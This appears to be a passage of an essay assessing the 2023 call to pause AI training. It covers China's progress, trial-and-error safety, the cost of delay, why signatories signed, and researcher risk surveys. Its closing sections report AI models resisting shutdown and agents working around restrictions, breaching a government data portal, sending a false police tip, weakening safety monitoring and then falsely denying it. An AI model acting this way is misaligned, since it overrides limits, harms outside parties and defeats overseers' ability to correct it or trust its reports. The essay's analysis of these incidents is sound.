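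China was planning its own restrictions on AI, though. On 11 April 2023, less than three weeks after the date on the letter, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that would have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI services to the public. The draft was evidence that Beijing would slow its own companies for its own reasons, chiefly control over information. But it restricted public services, and a company could have kept training models while it waited for approval.

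Chinese laboratories could also learn from American ones by reading published research, building on open-weight models, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. GPT-4 would have stayed on sale during a pause, so they could have kept learning from it. But they would have had no newer American model to copy, which might have slowed their own progress and reduced what they gained from the pause, especially if they depended heavily on American releases.

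By late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the frontier. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* describes Washington's surprise at one of them, Kimi K3, which suggested the gap was much smaller than many people had assumed. These models also cost far less than their American rivals and are gaining users around the world, including in the United States. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face and described a cycle in which adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Chinese models held several of the top spots on the usage leaderboard of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

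China narrowed the gap even though no American laboratory paused, which is evidence against the view that racing was enough to keep the lead. A pause in 2023 could still have done harm, because Chinese laboratories might have caught up sooner if their American competitors had stopped training. The estimate that the United States led by years was also a guess, so nobody knows exactly how much of that lead it lost. Chinese models have won American users largely by coming close to the frontier at a much lower price, which is weak evidence about the effect of a six-month break in training three years earlier. It is safer to infer that a six-month pause by the United States alone would put far more of its lead at risk in 2026 than it would have in 2023.

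China's government also worries about giving technology away. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) described meetings in which officials and technology companies discussed restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and the proposal also covered models that companies had not yet released to the public.

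These arguments assume that getting there first is worthwhile, which Katja Grace questioned in a 2023 article for Time. She argued that one side can get ahead and win a classic arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. In her view, whether to hurry depends on how much extra time improves safety, whether one side's precautions protect everyone, how bad it is to come second, and how others react. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he would do it more carefully than someone else would.

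In April 2026 Grace returned to the subject in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet. She wrote that countries may well be racing, but this doesn't prove that racing is in their interest, any more than a rival city's wooden horse is a reason to pull a bigger one through your own gates. China also may not be aiming at the same thing. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers' goal was not artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks.

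Grace's argument counters the assumption that a country must race because its rival does. It doesn't by itself show that slowing down alone is wise, since a reckless rival could still cause a disaster for everyone. Someone who thinks the danger is small, as Jeffries evidently does, has no reason to slow down.

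## Whether the letter rested on speculative risk

Jeffries has never laid out his case on risk step by step, but his essays and his March 2023 conversation with George Anadiotis contain four premises:

- Nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong with a new technology.
- People find the problems by using the technology, and then fix them.
- Delay costs people the benefits they would otherwise have had.
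- Nobody has good evidence for the predicted AI catastrophe.

He concludes that developers should keep building and that lawmakers should respond to harms that have actually happened.

"Let's Speed Up AI", which Jeffries may have written, attacks both faith in foresight and predictions of doom. In a passage Arnold quotes, it blames that faith on "a big drop in our risk tolerance". It also complains that an article calling for slower AI treated doom as inevitable. That article was probably Katja Grace's December 2022 essay. If so, the complaint is unfair, because Grace suggested holding off while the degree of danger was still unclear.

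The other two premises come mainly from the Freethink version of "Sabotaging the Miracle Machine". "You make things safe by building them, testing them, breaking them, and iterating," Jeffries writes. "If We Build It, Everyone Lives" is similarly optimistic, and in the opening lines on Reletter he tells readers that they are among the luckiest people ever to live. He also appears to reject the letter's concern about jobs, judging by the title of another article Freethink lists under his name, "No, AI won't take all the jobs. Here's why."

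Jeffries doubts that people can foresee harms, yet in the Freethink essay he writes that good regulation demands proof of harm in advance. If harms can't be foreseen, they can't be proved in advance, so no rule could apply before release. He might accept that, but someone who can't foresee what will go wrong also can't know that the damage will be small enough to repair.

### Learning from mistakes

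Trial and error works when people survive their errors and notice them in time to respond. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* supports much of Jeffries's position. It says that the method works in most technical fields, and that if it works for AI, humanity probably survives. But it argues that if AI does kill everyone, the most likely reason is that trial and error failed somewhere, so safety research should concentrate on those cases. This is a reason to prepare for such a failure, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

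Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks an AI catastrophe is nearly certain. Writing in Time within days of the letter's release, he argued that people who get superhuman AI wrong on the first try will not learn from the mistake, because they will be dead. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that a system that is able to take over the world, and wants to, will not give its makers another chance. Tests on weaker systems can't fully settle whether a more powerful one would take over, since a weak system has no opportunity to do so.

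Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist who signed the letter, made a milder version of this point to Struckman and Kupiec for *Why They're Worried* (2023). He said that you normally iterate, see what happens and revise, but that in one possible future with AI "you only have one shot at getting something right".

The error can also be hard to notice, as one of Jeffries's own examples shows. He writes that people ignore the danger of smoking because lung cancer takes decades to develop. He uses this to explain why the public overreacts to nuclear accidents, but cigarettes are also a product that millions of people used for a very long time before anyone fixed the problem. Similarly, leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s, and most countries took more than half a century to get rid of it.

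Some engineers can't learn by releasing a product and watching what happens. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* gives the example of NASA's Parker Solar Probe, whose builders had no way to try out the finished craft inside the Sun's outer atmosphere. They tested it piece by piece, checked the code against the design specification, and checked the specification against what the craft would have to do, and the probe worked. AI developers would struggle to copy them because nobody can write a full specification of how a general-purpose model should behave. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for results), told Struckman and Kupiec that a system will optimise the objective it has been given, which may not be what its designers wanted.

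Jeffries's favourite example of speed also involved testing before release. Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government paid companies to manufacture Covid-19 vaccines while they were still in clinical trials. If a vaccine had failed its trial, the government would have lost the money. This saved time, but the public still got the vaccines only after the regulator had approved them.

Many people who work on AI safety want to find faults and fix them as they appear. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares this to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would build safeguards good enough to catch a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, and then correct it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) similarly predicts that safety will come from several imperfect layers of defence, built both before and after deployment, rather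 than from one brilliant idea. This is close to Jeffries's method, except that much of the effort comes before release.

How much the method can be trusted depends largely on how quickly AI improves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the possibility of a "fast takeoff", a sudden jump to vastly superhuman systems. It therefore sees little need to plan for a distant future now, since society can prepare for each stage once the previous one has arrived. If that forecast is right, people will learn how to handle stronger systems from mistakes made with weaker ones, but if capabilities jump, those lessons may come too late or no longer apply. Jeffries's case depends on this forecast of gradual progress, but he doesn't argue for it.

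### What the delay would have cost

Jeffries's strongest passages are about people harmed by excessive caution. He describes Golden Rice, a crop that two scientists genetically modified in 1999 to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which blinds about half a million children a year. Activists fought it for decades, although nobody had credible evidence that it was unsafe to eat. The Argument's *When environmentalists choose panic over progress* gives much the same account of the delay and who suffered from it. Jeffries also cites a 2011 estimate that American restrictions on stem-cell research delayed the first treatments for type 1 diabetes and macular degeneration, a cause of blindness, by at least five years.

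His nuclear figures are less reliable. He credits American reactors with preventing 1.8 million deaths since 1971 and estimates that doubling or tripling the fleet would have prevented another two to four million. The first number comes from a 2013 study by Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, which covered nuclear power worldwide. American plants have produced roughly a third of that power, so his estimate should be cut to about a third, which would still mean a terrible loss of hundreds of thousands of lives.

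In these cases people could estimate the loss because they knew what the technology did. The delays also lasted five years or more, whereas the letter's signatories wanted a six-month pause, and only for models stronger than GPT-4. Jeffries's own AI example, the prediction of protein shapes, didn't need such a model, since DeepMind's AlphaFold had largely solved that problem by the end of 2020.

A pause postpones benefits. If B(t) is the benefit that models above the line would have brought in month t without a pause, a pause of P months costs the following amount by month T:

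Loss = B(T − P + 1) + … + B(T)

This loss is the benefit of the last P months before T. For a six-month pause, it is small while the stronger models do little, and it grows as they become useful. It is an upper estimate, since laboratories could have kept buying chips and doing research during the pause, then made up some of the lost time.

Jeffries would reply that lost years compound. He writes that stopping research for a decade does "untold damage to the exponential curve". But a six-month pause by itself delays progress by six months, however fast that progress is. The delay grows only if the pause also damages the field's ability to do research, as the stem-cell restrictions did when laboratories closed and biologists left the country. A long moratorium could do that, but six months seems unlikely to, because companies could keep their staff and go on selling their products.

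A rough calculation shows how much the pause would have had to reduce the risk of human extinction to justify the delay. Suppose, to be as generous to Jeffries as possible, that AI will one day prevent every death and that a six-month pause delays that day by six months. About 30 million people die every six months, out of a world population of about 8 billion. Counting only people now alive, the pause breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by 30 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points. If AI will prevent only one death in ten, the pause breaks even at 0.04 points.

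The thresholds are low, but they apply to the reduction in risk, and a large risk doesn't guarantee a large reduction. Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities and thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. If so, a six-month pause would provide very little of the time needed.

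Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted a cap on training compute that would fall over time, tracking of every specialised chip sold, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. On the same generous assumption about AI's benefits, a 30-year halt would result in 1.8 billion deaths, and to be worthwhile it would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 22 percentage points. Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die otherwise, would think the halt justified, but for someone who puts the total risk at 5%, it would be a catastrophe. Jeffries's argument about delay is therefore much stronger against Yudkowsky's proposal than against the letter's.

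### What the signatories feared

In spring 2023 Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, along with nearly all the early signatories connected to MIT. Their 143 emails drew 37 contributions, some through online forms, and they spoke to 21 people. The participants lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

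Struckman and Kupiec found that almost none of the signatories they studied had much hope of a pause when they signed, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that some passages of the letter warned of. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed anyway, to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give companies cover to be cautious.

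They worried mostly about things that had already begun or looked close: convincing falsehoods, fraud with cloned voices, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, and the concentration of power in a few companies. A minority feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it.

The sample is small, and about three-quarters of those contacted did not contribute. It also overrepresents MIT, and signatories who joined early at the Future of Life Institute's personal invitation may differ from the tens of thousands who signed later. Still, it is good evidence that many respected experts signed for reasons that had little to do with science fiction, so calling the whole letter speculative misdescribes their reasons.

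Their answers create a different problem for the letter, though, because fraud, falsehoods and unhealthy attachment came from systems people were already using, which the pause would have left available. Jeffries's approach of watching for harm and then punishing or repairing it is also fairly well suited to cloned-voice fraud, which victims notice and survive. A pause on training stronger models makes most sense as a response to future dangers, including the existential ones that most of these signatories did not expect.

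Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made a similar criticism of the letter. Its first footnote cited their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the harms of large language models. In a public reply on 31 March 2023, they objected that the signatories had focused on hypothetical digital minds and passed over worker exploitation, data taken without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They shared Jeffries's scepticism about the predicted catastrophe but drew the opposite conclusion about regulation, calling for laws that would require companies to disclose synthetic media and document their training data and models.

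Some signatories shared the concern about present harms. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for people in poor countries who screen disturbing content for technology companies. He also disagreed that regulation stifles innovation, and said aviation rules had made flying both innovative and safe. Jeffries also uses aviation as an example, but he credits engineers rather than regulation.

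### How many researchers shared the fear

The fear of extinction was common among AI researchers before the letter appeared. Grace (2023) wrote in Time, in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, that nearly half the researchers in a survey saw a significant chance of an extremely bad outcome. Her organisation, AI Impacts, had surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2022 and received 738 responses, a response rate of about 17%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction, and 48% gave at least 10%.

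AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023 with a larger group of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. About two-thirds still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

These numbers show that worry wasn't limited to eccentrics, but they are poor measurements of the risk. In the 2022 survey, one group's median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Another group, asked only about cases where this happened because people lost control of AI, gave 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so at least part of the difference must come from chance or the wording. The researchers' forecasts were also unstable. Their combined estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming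 people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two surveys. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on civilisation.

### The record since 2023

Models far stronger than GPT-4 have since produced some of the benefits Jeffries expected. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described AI-generated algorithms from OpenAI that multiply whole numbers slightly faster than most experts had believed possible. Jeffries reported in his newsletter around November 2025 that almost every senior engineer he knew had largely stopped writing code by hand, which had not been true six months earlier. Reletter lists that issue as "AI Writes 100% of My Code and 0% of My Code".

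These gains support his premise that delay has a downside. A six-month pause in 2023 might have delayed each of them by up to six months. The pause would probably not have affected another success, DeepMind's hurricane forecasts, because they come from a specialised weather model.

The same progress makes the predicted catastrophe less speculative in one respect. The catastrophe requires AI that can outperform people at difficult work. In 2023 a sceptic could still doubt that such systems would arrive soon, but they now exist in parts of mathematics. The catastrophe also requires systems that act against their makers' wishes, and evidence of this has also grown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported experiments in which models resisted being shut down.

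Companies have since disclosed incidents outside the laboratory. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

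By the middle of that month, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), according to Fortune. One agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable. ABC News reported two further cases, in which OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so.

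Nobody died in these incidents, and the companies could respond to them, as one would expect from Jeffries's premise about finding and fixing problems. None of them shows that AI will cause a catastrophe. But they make it harder to claim there is no evidence of models evading human control, even if OpenAI thinks the tampering with its monitors may have been benign and the result of too much persistence.

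These incidents also show weaknesses in Jeffries's method of learning from mistakes after public release. Nobody detected or reported the Philadelphia tip for two months, and the Australian government learned of a June breach only in September. Agents that disable monitoring can keep people from noticing errors at all. Anthropic's cases happened during evaluations and internal use, so outsiders were exposed to mistakes before the kind of release Jeffries wanted people to learn from.
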